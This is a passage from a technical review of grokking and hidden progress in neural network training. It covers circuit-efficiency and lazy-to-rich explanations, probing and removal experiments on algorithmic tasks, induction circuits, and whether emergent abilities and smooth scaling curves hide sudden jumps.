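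Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a similar replacement in parity with three hidden inputs out of 40. They trained networks of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 fixed examples, with weight decay. At each checkpoint, they removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights and counted how many were needed to keep the predictions the same. This number fell by orders of magnitude just as the test loss dropped. In five runs, the final networks needed 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Eight is enough to give each combination of the three hidden inputs its own neuron, and Merrill and colleagues also found a construction with six.

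The few neurons that eventually dominated had about the same average weight norm as the others until slightly before the jump. Then their norms grew rapidly while the others' shrank. On this measure, parity shows much less early growth than modular addition. But the norm measures only the size of a neuron's weights, and the weights can align with the relevant inputs before they grow.

The dense network that dominates earlier doesn't purely memorise either. Merrill and colleagues found that, on an addition table, test accuracy before grokking matched the share of unseen pairs whose reverse was in the training set. The network had apparently learned that $a+b$ equals $b+a$ long before it learned to add. For division, which has no such symmetry, accuracy before grokking was near zero.

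### From fixed features to learned features

Efficiency can't be the whole explanation, because some networks grok without weight decay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm increased.

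They explain the delay by how much the network's features change. Features are the quantities a network computes from an input and then combines into an answer. If the weights $w$ stay close to their starting values $w_0$, the output is approximately

$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

In lazy training, the weights move so little that the gradients at the start act as fixed features, and training only changes how strongly the network uses each one. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant $\alpha$ makes training lazier, because smaller weight changes can then fit the data.

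Kumar and colleagues worked this out for a network whose output is the sum of a linear and a quadratic part, trained on a purely quadratic target:

$$f(x)=\alpha\,\bar w\cdot x+\frac{\alpha\epsilon}{2}\,x^\top M x,\qquad y(x)=\tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average of the neurons' weight vectors, $M$ is the average of their products with themselves, and $\epsilon$ sets how well the initial features suit the task. For inputs of $D$ numbers, a network with fixed features needs about $D^2$ examples, while one that learns its features needs roughly $D$. Between those amounts, the network first fits the training examples partly with the linear part, which is uncorrelated with the target on new inputs and adds $\alpha^2\lVert\bar w\rVert^2/D$ to the test loss. After one or two thousand epochs, the weights begin to line up with $\beta$, the linear part shrinks and the test loss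 falls. The linear part also masks progress, but it is a badly chosen function rather than a list of stored answers.

Changing $\alpha$ could lengthen or remove the delay in several kinds of network, including the modular-addition transformer. In that transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1.4 restored it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps by pushing the network out of lazy training. But the transformer departed from the fixed-feature approximation long before it generalised. They therefore describe the shift from lazy to rich training as sufficient but not necessary for delayed generalisation.

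### Representation and readout

If features really were fixed during the plateau, nothing useful would be growing there. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tested this by splitting each network at its last layer:

$$f(x)=W\phi(x)$$

The representation $\phi(x)$ is the list of numbers that reaches the last layer, and the readout $W$ is the matrix that turns it into scores. They followed the two with four kinds of measurement that require no knowledge of the algorithm:

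| Measurement | How it works | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Critical dimension | Project the representations onto random subspaces and find how many dimensions are needed to separate two classes at least half the time | Lower values mean better-separated classes |
| Class geometry | Measure each class's spread and dimension, and how far the classes line up | How the separation comes about |
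| Linear probe | Freeze the representation and train a new readout with strong weight decay | Whether the network's own readout makes good use of the representation |
| Kernel alignment | Compare the similarity of representations with whether they share an answer | How quickly a new readout would start to learn |

Chou and colleagues trained a transformer and a simpler fully connected network on three tasks: addition modulo 113, composition of permutations of five objects, and parity with three hidden inputs out of 40. They trained each network on each task from three random starts. Every run showed grokking except two of the three runs of the transformer on parity.

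The critical dimension fell gradually in all six combinations of task and network. Before test accuracy began to rise, it had undergone 20 to 80 per cent of its total fall on training inputs and 5 to 50 per cent of its total fall on test inputs. So the representation was improving during the plateau, which contradicts a strict version of the fixed-feature account.

The figures for test inputs are more informative, because memorisation can also group training examples by their answers. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) describes an experiment by Han and colleagues in which such grouping appeared during memorisation, and suppressing it did not prevent generalisation. The low end of the range, 5 per cent, is weak evidence of early growth. Class separation also doesn't identify a circuit, so these results are stronger evidence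 of gradual improvement than of the gradual assembly of a particular algorithm.

Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout adapts quickly to the training data while the representation catches up slowly. Kernel alignment was much higher on training inputs than on test inputs. The gap was typically largest after the network had fitted its training set but before test accuracy rose, and it shrank as the network generalised. In comparison runs without grokking, the gap was much smaller. However, kernel alignment is calculated from only the representation and the labels, not the actual readout $W$. The gap therefore suggests that a readout would learn the training examples more easily, but it also shows that the representation was better organised for those examples.

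### A delay without hidden progress

A delayed rise in test accuracy doesn't guarantee that anything useful is growing during the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by using 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and multiplying the starting weights by a constant. They call both changes nonstandard.

One explanation for the delay is the size of the weights. A network with large weights fits the training images easily but generalises poorly, and weight decay only slowly shrinks the weights to a size that generalises better. If the training loss is negligible, a weight norm that starts at $w_0$ reaches a suitable value $w_c$ after a time of about $\ln(w_0/w_c)/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the weight decay. In a small artificial task, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the weight decay, while the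 time to fit the training data didn't depend on it.

Chou and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with starting weights six times the usual size. During the plateau, the linear probe became less accurate and the critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse. The network's readout also generalised much worse than the probe. Test accuracy eventually reached only about 80 per cent. With ordinary starting weights and 10,000 images, the delay and the warning signs disappeared. Chou and colleagues therefore regard this case as an artefact of the training recipe.

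That comparison changed both the starting weights and the number of images, but Liu and colleagues had already found that either change could reduce or remove the delay. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that a cross-entropy version of MNIST grokking required a dataset of only 200 images, and attributes the late improvement entirely to shrinking weights. The late rise may thus come from the gradual correction of poor starting weights rather than the hidden growth of a mechanism. Either process could produce a flat test curve followed by a rise, so the curve alone isn't enough to tell which occurred.

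### Which experiments separate the explanations

All these explanations have the network fit its training data quickly in a way that generalises poorly, then replace that solution more slowly. They differ in what they predict when researchers change the training or look inside the network:

| | Grokking without weight decay | Training on a small subset after grokking | Representation during the plateau |
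|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | Needs some other pressure towards efficient circuits | The network loses the rule | Can improve as the rule grows |
| Fixed to learned features | Possible | Gives no clear reason to lose the rule | Barely changes, on a strict reading |
| Representation and readout | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | Improves slowly |
| Observed | Yes, with rising weight norm | The network loses the rule | Improves in all six combinations |

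Kumar and colleagues' runs without weight decay show that a falling weight norm isn't necessary for grokking. Varma and colleagues accept that their theory is incomplete for such cases, and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. But ungrokking is hard to explain as a shift from fixed to learned features, since the network has already learned the features and the rule still fits all its data. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation remains unclear.

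The explanations can also apply to the same run. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training in two phases. The network first moves quickly to the solution reached with nearly fixed features, then drifts slowly through solutions that fit the data, towards one with a smaller norm. With weight decay, the network can therefore learn new features and become more efficient at the same time.

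Repeating the ungrokking experiment without weight decay would help distinguish between two explanations. If weight decay alone causes the network to revert to memorising on a small subset, the network should keep its general rule. If gradient descent is itself biased towards efficient circuits, the network should still lose the rule, but more slowly.

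## Features that appear before they lower the loss

In grokking, memorised answers hide a network's progress, but Naidu and colleagues found intermediate results inside networks that were trained only on new examples and were still failing at the task. It is harder to establish whether these intermediate results were already lowering the loss.

### Reading intermediate results during the plateau

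The study covers 18,544 training runs, between about 1,300 and 3,600 for each of ten tasks. Three tasks (addition, multiplication and a nested majority vote) use strings of bits. Five use graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, and the other two require finding the best selection from a list. On four of the six tasks with a clear jump, the loss stayed roughly constant and then fell to near zero. On multiplication and breadth-first search, it declined slowly and then steeply.

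Each task has a textbook algorithm, so Naidu and colleagues knew which intermediate values to look for. Binary addition needs a carry from each column to the next. Breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting point, needs a queue of points to visit next.

Naidu and colleagues looked for these values with linear probes. A probe takes the list of numbers $x$ that the network holds at one layer and one position in the sequence, computes $w\cdot x+b$, and predicts, say, a carry of 1 if the result is positive. Training a probe changes only $w$ and $b$, and the network stays fixed. They trained each probe on 10,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 others. They did the same with untrained networks, because even random weights pass on some information about the input.

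The carry and the queue were readable before the loss fell. So was whether the previous number was negative, a value from the task of finding the stretch of numbers with the largest sum. This held within single training runs and across runs with increasing amounts of computation. The carries for the first few columns became readable first in the addition task, while the later positions came first in breadth-first search. Other values, such as the largest sum of any stretch ending at the current number, became readable only during or after the drop.

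A probe can overstate what a network has worked out. If $x_j$ and $y_j$ are now the two input bits in column $j$, the carry out of column $i$ is 1 exactly when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{i}2^{\,j-1}(x_j+y_j)\;\ge\;2^{\,i}.$$

Computing the carry means comparing a weighted sum of input bits with a threshold, which is what a linear probe does. If the network had only gathered copies of the right input bits in one place, the probe could do the adding itself. The comparison with untrained networks doesn't rule this out, since training could improve how the network gathers the bits without teaching it to add them. The probes therefore show that during the plateau the network had collected the information needed to compute the carry, but it may not yet have computed it.

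### What removing a feature shows

To test whether the networks used these values, Naidu and colleagues removed them. A probe output of zero means that the probe finds both answers equally likely, so they moved $x$ the shortest distance that makes the output zero:

$$x^*=x-\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Everything at right angles to $w$ stays the same. They then compared the network's accuracy with its average accuracy over 32 removals, each of a random direction.

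| Task and input size | Value removed | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | −43.6 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0.0 |
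| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Next bit of the first number | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | −0.05 |

The results for the carry and the queue are strong, but those for the next bit of the first number are erratic. Addition needs that bit at every length, yet removing it made no difference at 16 bits and severely hurt performance at 32. One possible reason is that some networks hold the same information in several places. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found such redundancy in a small transformer with eight attention heads in its second layer. The strongest head could reach 98 per cent accuracy alone, but deleting it lowered accuracy by only about 1 per cent because the other heads compensated. A removal with no effect is weak evidence that a feature is useless.

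Even the strong results concern networks that had finished learning. The 16-bit addition network had a loss of less than a billionth, and removing the carry raised it to about 0.03. The finished network clearly depended on the carry, but the carry may not have been useful when it first appeared, because the parts of the network that use it may not have formed yet.

The feature may also have changed in the meantime. After the jump, many of the early features became harder to read again, although they remained easier to read than in an untrained network. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the networks may have switched to other representations. If so, the direction that matters at the end may differ from the one that formed during the plateau.

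The paper's descriptions of the early features don't quite agree. Its abstract states that they "do not by themselves improve the output loss", whereas its discussion states that any reduction in loss is "small until all sub-features are aligned". Only the first would contradict stepwise payoff. The reported removals can't be used to tell which description is right, because they were done on trained networks and not on checkpoints from the plateau.

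### What a carry is worth on its own

For binary addition, one can work out the answer directly. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three bits are 1: the two input bits in that column and the carry from the column before. With random inputs, the best possible accuracy on an output bit is:

| Bits the network uses | Second output bit | Tenth output bit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| The carry | 50% | 50% |
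| The two input bits | 75% | 50.1% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

Using the carry alone is no better than guessing. The two input bits alone help in the second column, where a carry arrives only a quarter of the time, but they hardly help by the tenth, where one arrives nearly half the time. So a partial solution helps in the early columns, while the later ones are close to pure parity. This may be part of why the features for early columns formed first.

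The final output bit is an exception because it has no input bits of its own and equals the last carry, so the carry is useful there immediately. Gopalani and Hu saw this in a transformer that added numbers of up to four decimal digits. During the plateau, it learned to predict the leading digit of the sum, which is the overall carry, while it still failed on the other digits. In another of their tasks, a network had to rearrange a list in a given order, and during the plateau it learned to output the right symbols in the wrong order. Partial solutions like these lower the loss early, and the plateau then reflects the parts of the task the network hasn't yet learned.

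Gopalani and Hu also used their task of adding neighbouring numbers to test which parts of a network caused the delay. They gave a new network the embeddings and attention weights from a finished one and trained everything else from scratch. The new network learned quickly, without a noticeable plateau. When they instead supplied the finished neuron layers, or the finished embeddings and output weights, the plateau remained. The attention pattern was the slow part to learn, and the other parts were useful as soon as it was in place.

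### An intermediate result before its use

A network can also compute an intermediate result long before it can use it. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 40,000 artificial facts like "Barack's wife is Michelle" and on questions that chain two facts, such as when Barack's wife was born. The researchers kept 2,000 of the facts out of these chained questions and used them for testing. They could check whether a network had identified the person linking the two facts, here Michelle, by decoding its intermediate states into names.

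The network mastered its training questions in about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to find the middle person in the test questions too, but its final answers settled only after a million steps. For most of that time, only the first half of the computation worked on the test questions.

The first half was still useful, because finding the middle person helped the network answer the chained questions in the training set. When the researchers added training questions that used the held-back facts in both positions, the network generalised within 300,000 steps, without a long grokking delay. It reached the correct answers through the middle person, as the grokked network had. The researchers conclude that grokking gradually connected more facts to an existing reasoning path rather than creating a new one.

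With extra questions that used the held-back facts only in the second position, accuracy still rose late, but the network didn't reach its answers through the middle person. All these results come from transformers that reuse the same layers for both steps. Ordinary transformers often fail to chain facts this way.

### What builds a part that is useless alone?

It is unclear why training would build a part of a network that helps only in combination with other parts. Nanda and colleagues studied an especially clear case of this puzzle, using a task in which a stretch of a random sequence appears twice. In 4 7 1 9 6 2 7 1 9 5, for example, the repeated stretch is 7 1 9, so the network should predict 9 after the second 1.

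A two-layer transformer can solve this with two parts. The first marks every symbol with the one before it. The second, called an induction head, searches for an earlier symbol marked with the current one and predicts that symbol. The pair is the usual example of parts that need each other. The search is useless without the marks, and the marks are useless without the search because the rest of the sequence is random, so the previous symbol gives no information about the next one. The network still learned the task, with a sudden drop in loss.

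Nanda and colleagues considered three explanations. Weak versions of many circuits might be present from the start, with training amplifying the useful ones. The weights might change at random until they form a half-working combination. Or each part of a circuit might first be useful for something else, as a light-sensitive patch of skin is useful to an animal before a lens evolves.

**Amplification** has the most support. A head with random weights may spread its attention evenly over the earlier symbols. If there are ten, a tenth of its output comes from the previous symbol, leaving a faint mark. Faint marks can help the search a little, and as the search improves, making the marks clearer helps more. The same mutual strengthening made the product model accelerate and picked out the hidden inputs in parity.

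*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) proves that this route is possible in a simplified version of the problem. Three gradient steps, each on a different weight matrix, are enough to build the circuit from a random start. The first step trains the second layer to produce the right outputs while attention is still spread almost evenly. The second uses those outputs to direct the search, and the third makes the marks precise. Each later step has a gradient to follow because of the earlier ones. Ordinary training changes all the matrices at once, so the proof does not show that real networks follow this sequence.

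Networks that learn modular addition give more direct evidence. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) examined many random initializations and found that frequencies with a larger initial strength or gradient were more likely to survive to the end of training. This agrees with the competition between frequencies that He and colleagues derived for the same task.

An experiment that supplied finished parts of a circuit during training also fits this account. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* divided an induction circuit into marking, matching, and copying the answer to the output. In an ordinary run, the drop in loss took about 200,000 steps. When the experimenters supplied perfect marks from the beginning, it took about 75,000. When they supplied everything except copying, the loss fell smoothly with no plateau. It also fell much more smoothly when only matching was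 missing. Since the parts were easy to learn separately, the plateau came mainly from their dependence on each other. But the experiment only measured how useful a part is when the others are complete, and amplification also requires a part to be somewhat useful while the others are still weak.

Random wandering is a poor explanation, since the parity and modular-addition experiments both gave evidence against it. Chance matters mainly because it determines which weak versions of features are strongest at the start of training.

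Prior use can't fully explain this, since neither part has another use in the repeated-sequence task, but it can make a large difference in other tasks. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to label handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two labelled characters followed by an unlabelled third from the same class as one of them. The network could always copy the label from the matching example, but it could recall the label from training only if each class kept the same label across sequences.

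The networks quickly learned to copy when they could use either copying or recall, but stalled on a long plateau when copying was the only option. This was because the two strategies shared the second layer. Singh and colleagues took the second layer and output weights from a trained network that relied on recall and put them into a network that could only copy, which then learned quickly.

Those weights might have kept traces of copying, because the finished network had copied labels earlier in training. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with weights from a network whose training data never rewarded copying. Weights saved between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences still helped, while earlier and later ones did not. So a part that training builds for one purpose can remove the plateau for another, but probably only until that part becomes too specialised. This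 could matter for planners, because predicting what happens next is useful in many tasks that involve no choice of action.

### Gains too small or too local to show

Parts might also lower the loss as soon as they appear, but by too little to notice. When two answers are equally likely, raising the probability of the right one from $\frac12$ to $\frac12+\delta$ on average lowers the cross-entropy by about $2\delta^2$. If a network improves from 50 to 51 per cent on one of the 17 output bits in 16-bit addition, the loss on that bit falls by 0.0002, and the average loss across all 17 bits falls from 0.69315 to 0.69314. On a test set of 1,000 examples, the random error in the average would be about three times this gain. Even an improvement to 60 per cent on that bit would lower the average by only about 0.001.

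*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found many sudden improvements by breaking the loss down instead of averaging it over all the data. The more the timing of these improvements varied, the harder they were to see in the overall loss curve.

The loss can also stay flat while features improve because something else is raising it. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* studied a transformer in which a multiplier on the output scores slowly shrank during training, making the network less confident. Without that shrinkage, the training loss fell while accuracy on unseen pairs rose. The improving features had been lowering the loss, but the falling confidence had offset their effect.

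But some features improve without lowering the loss. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) tracked how well the first layer of a network aligned with the features that the task required. When the researchers froze the deeper layers, the alignment kept rising but the loss stayed flat. Freezing those layers halfway through a run stopped the loss from falling, and unfreezing them made a flat loss fall, while the alignment rose in both cases. Better features lowered the loss only when the next layer could adapt to them. Of the deeper layers, letting only the second layer train was enough to remove the plateau, but letting only the layer next to the output train was not.

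This network trained with polar updates, whose size does not shrink with the gradient, and its flat loss curve was an average over cycles in the loss. Descent is guaranteed to lower the loss at every moment only when it takes very small steps along the gradient, so that guarantee does not apply here. This result does not settle whether features can improve for long without lowering the loss under more common optimisers.

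### How far stepwise payoff survives

Networks can learn a task even if some of its parts don't lower the loss by themselves when they first appear. The strict version of stepwise payoff, which requires every part to do so, is therefore false. A carry in a middle column doesn't lower the loss without the input bits, and the marks in a random sequence don't lower it without the search, but networks learn both tasks.

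A weaker claim is still plausible, that strengthening one part lowers the objective because weak versions of the other parts are already present. The evidence for amplification supports this claim, and in modular addition the excluded loss measured something close to this effect for whole frequencies. The effect would be enough for gradient descent to build the mechanism, though possibly very slowly if many parts depend on each other.

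The weaker version has not been tested for the carry and the queue. One could test it by removing the carry at checkpoints on the plateau and measuring the loss on each output bit separately. With a million test examples, the random error would be a tenth of the reduction in loss from predicting a bit correctly 51 per cent of the time. If the loss on any bit rose, the carry was already useful at that point. If not, the carry must have formed for some other reason, perhaps as a side effect of gathering the input bits.

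## Averages and pass-fail scores in language models

Most of the networks described so far learned a single task, so researchers could watch the loss on that task directly. A language model learns many tasks at once, and people usually track its progress by its average loss over all text and the share of test questions it answers correctly. Pass-fail scoring of those questions can make a gradual improvement look sudden, and the average loss can fall smoothly even when the model improves suddenly on many individual tasks.

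### How pass-fail scoring creates a jump

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{20}$.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers wholly right |
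|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 removes two errors from the average answer and adds about one point to the pass-fail score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 removes slightly fewer errors and adds 70 points. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model at 0.70 would score zero about 92 per cent of the time, the same as a model with no ability.

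Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this arithmetic in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to challenge reports of "emergent abilities", which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. They compared models of different sizes, but the arithmetic also applies to checkpoints from one training run.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. The share of fully correct answers seemed to jump as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

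Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there appeared under two pass-fail scores, multiple-choice grade and exact match. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. They also created a jump on purpose. Their image networks got steadily better at reconstructing photographs, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff.

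Pass-fail scores are still valid. A computer program with one wrong token may not run, so a model's usefulness can jump even if nothing inside it changed suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues also don't claim that every jump is an illusion. Their argument can't explain grokking in modular addition, for example, where the answer is a single token and the cross-entropy itself drops suddenly.

### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

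*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested whether pass-fail scoring explains sudden jumps on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and C-Eval, a similar set in Chinese. Accuracy began to improve markedly once a model's pre-training loss fell below a certain level, and so did two continuous measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. Pass-fail scoring therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the models may have suddenly learned how to handle the multiple-choice format rather than the material being tested.

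*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids multiple choice by tracking individual prompts through training. It compares ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, of Pythia, an open family of language models with published checkpoints. One prompt lists the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and the model has to predict the 9 that comes next. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never made it.

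To find out what had changed, the researchers replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads in the checkpoint just before the jump with those from the checkpoint just after. This recovered most of the improvement, so the rest of the network must have been nearly ready before the jump. Gopalani and Hu had also found that attention patterns were the bottleneck in their small transformer.

However, these checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the researchers chose the 16 heads that helped most on that prompt. The attention patterns might have formed gradually between the two checkpoints, or started forming earlier but been too weak to affect the answer. The experiment is good evidence of a real jump in behaviour, but it doesn't show how suddenly the mechanism formed.

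### Runs that split into successes and failures

Researchers usually train only one model of each size, which is risky if identical training can give very different results. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size to add long numbers. The runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The researchers trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that succeeded and one that failed. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size.

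Scores can jump between model sizes even when the chance of a successful training run rises steadily. Suppose successful runs score 90 per cent, failed runs score zero, and four increasingly large models succeed in 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of runs. The average score rises steadily from 18 to 36, 54 and 72 per cent, but the most common score jumps from zero to 90 between the second and third sizes. Someone who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump too, because each run scores either zero or 90.

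The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. They also found a split in a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights. Training it from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so they reset its last attention layer and output weights 80 times and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 10 per cent MMLU questions, the runs formed two clusters whether measured by accuracy or loss. But runs in the lower cluster had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, and the upper cluster began at 25 per cent, the score from guessing, so the split seems to mostly reflect whether a run learned the format rather than how much it knew.

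Runs can fail for at least two reasons. In parity, the starting weights strongly affect how long a network takes to succeed, so slow runs fail when the training budget is fixed. Some of the small Pythia models may also have run out of training time. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, small transformers were trained to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler shortcut. Most of the six-layer networks learned the correct rule, but some consistently applied the shortcut, and more training might not help them.

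Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some, but not all, reported jumps. They say it is still unknown which of the remaining jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms.

### Smooth curves made of jumps

Averaging, by contrast, can make sudden improvements look gradual. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers, which gives six output digits, and plotted the loss on each digit separately. Each digit's loss dropped suddenly, but at a different time. The overall loss, which averages the six, showed only a series of small bumps. With hundreds of skills instead of six digits, the bumps would be too small to see. Nanda and colleagues suggested that the smooth loss curves of large models might be made up of many such drops.

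Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used skills first. If the $k$-th most common skill is needed with a probability proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, a model that has learned the first $n$ skills still has an avoidable loss of

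$$L_n-L_\infty\;\propto\;\sum_{k>n}k^{-(\alpha+1)}\;\approx\;\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it is used, then $n$ grows like $S^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ after $S$ training steps, and the avoidable loss shrinks like $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. This is a power law, the kind of smooth curve that language-model losses usually follow. With $\alpha=0.4$, a model trained for ten times as long learns about five times as many skills, but its avoidable loss only halves because the later skills are rarer.

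Michaud and colleagues built a task that meets these assumptions. It combines 500 parity problems, each based on its own hidden set of three inputs out of 100, and some problems appear far more often than others. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss followed a smooth power law.

Real text fitted the theory less neatly. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at a single size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several. They suggest that predicting those tokens takes several skills. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if each skill improved gradually, so the result doesn't show whether skills are all-or-nothing.

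Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found stronger evidence by following individual tokens. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the loss on a typical token stayed level, fell over a fairly short stretch of training and then levelled off again. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss to estimate when the model had learned it. These learning times, combined with one average shape for the drop, closely reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve. The result held across more than a hundred runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. When they gave more weight to text containing tokens that the model was about to learn, the overall loss fell 11 per cent faster.

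An S-curve fitted to a noisy record captures the largest fall, so the good fit doesn't show that every token had only one jump. Results also differ on how predictable the jumps are. For the tokens that Wang and colleagues show from three separate runs, the drops came at similar times, whereas abilities in the Pythia models appeared at very different times from run to run. The Pythia models were smaller, and the prompts depended on particular attention patterns, which may explain the difference.

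Frequency may not determine the order of learning, either. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that learning time should be inversely proportional to frequency only under plain gradient descent, which is not how most language models are trained. Skills can also depend on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work on language-model checkpoints in which models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. For a mechanism with many parts, such as a planner, this dependence could matter more than how often the finished mechanism is useful.

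### Splitting the loss by example and by direction

If a token depends on several skills, even its own loss curve can hide a jump. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore split the loss in two ways at once, by example and by direction in weight space. A direction here is a fixed combination of changes to the weights. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), starts from an approximation for the change in loss on one example $x$ between two checkpoints:

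$$L(x;\theta_{t+1})-L(x;\theta_t)\approx\sum_b\big(b\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big)$$

The sum runs over a set of perpendicular directions $b$. Each term multiplies the slope of the example's loss along one direction by the distance the weights moved in that direction. The full method adds a correction for curvature. Suppose the slopes along two directions are −2 and 1.5, and the weights move 0.1 along each. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.15, so the ordinary loss curve would show a fall of only 0.05. POLCA records both effects.

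Adding up these changes over training gives a curve for each example along each direction. POLCA then groups examples whose curves along the same direction have similar shapes, on the assumption that they rely on the same skill. It uses the directions in which the loss has the sharpest curvature at successive checkpoints. It discards any direction along which the average loss rose over training, since the weights may have been oscillating there.

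The researchers first tried this on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping output digits by their ordinary loss curves roughly separated them by position, but didn't identify the digits that needed a carry. Only 51 per cent of the digits in the best of these groups needed one, compared with 97 per cent in the best POLCA group. That POLCA group also contained about three quarters of the carries that remained after the method had removed outliers. The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because it had many directions in which to find a good group, while the ordinary loss offered only one set of groups. Still, carries made up at least 90 per cent of each of POLCA's three best groups.

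About 36 per cent of the POLCA groups had what the paper calls a hidden breakthrough, meaning that their pace changed most sharply after the average loss had levelled off at around step 1,000. None of the ordinary groups did. This definition sets no minimum size for the change, and any curve has a sharpest change somewhere, so the figure probably includes some minor ones. The choice of directions mattered more for finding late changes than for finding carries. Random directions still gave a group with 90 per cent carries, but only 3 per cent of their groups had a hidden breakthrough.

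Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as commas after a parenthetical phrase. Several groups changed suddenly along one direction while their ordinary loss fell smoothly. Along another direction, two similar kinds of noun phrase moved opposite ways, so an average over both would have hidden much of the change.

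The method takes a lot of compute and needs frequent checkpoints, so the experiments used small models. One direction may also mix several skills, and the automatic labels can describe only grammatical patterns. More importantly for the question of hidden progress, the researchers didn't remove any part of the network to see which examples it then handled worse. Their groups show which examples improved together, but not which circuit was responsible or whether it had been growing beforehand.

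### Delayed generalisation during pre-training

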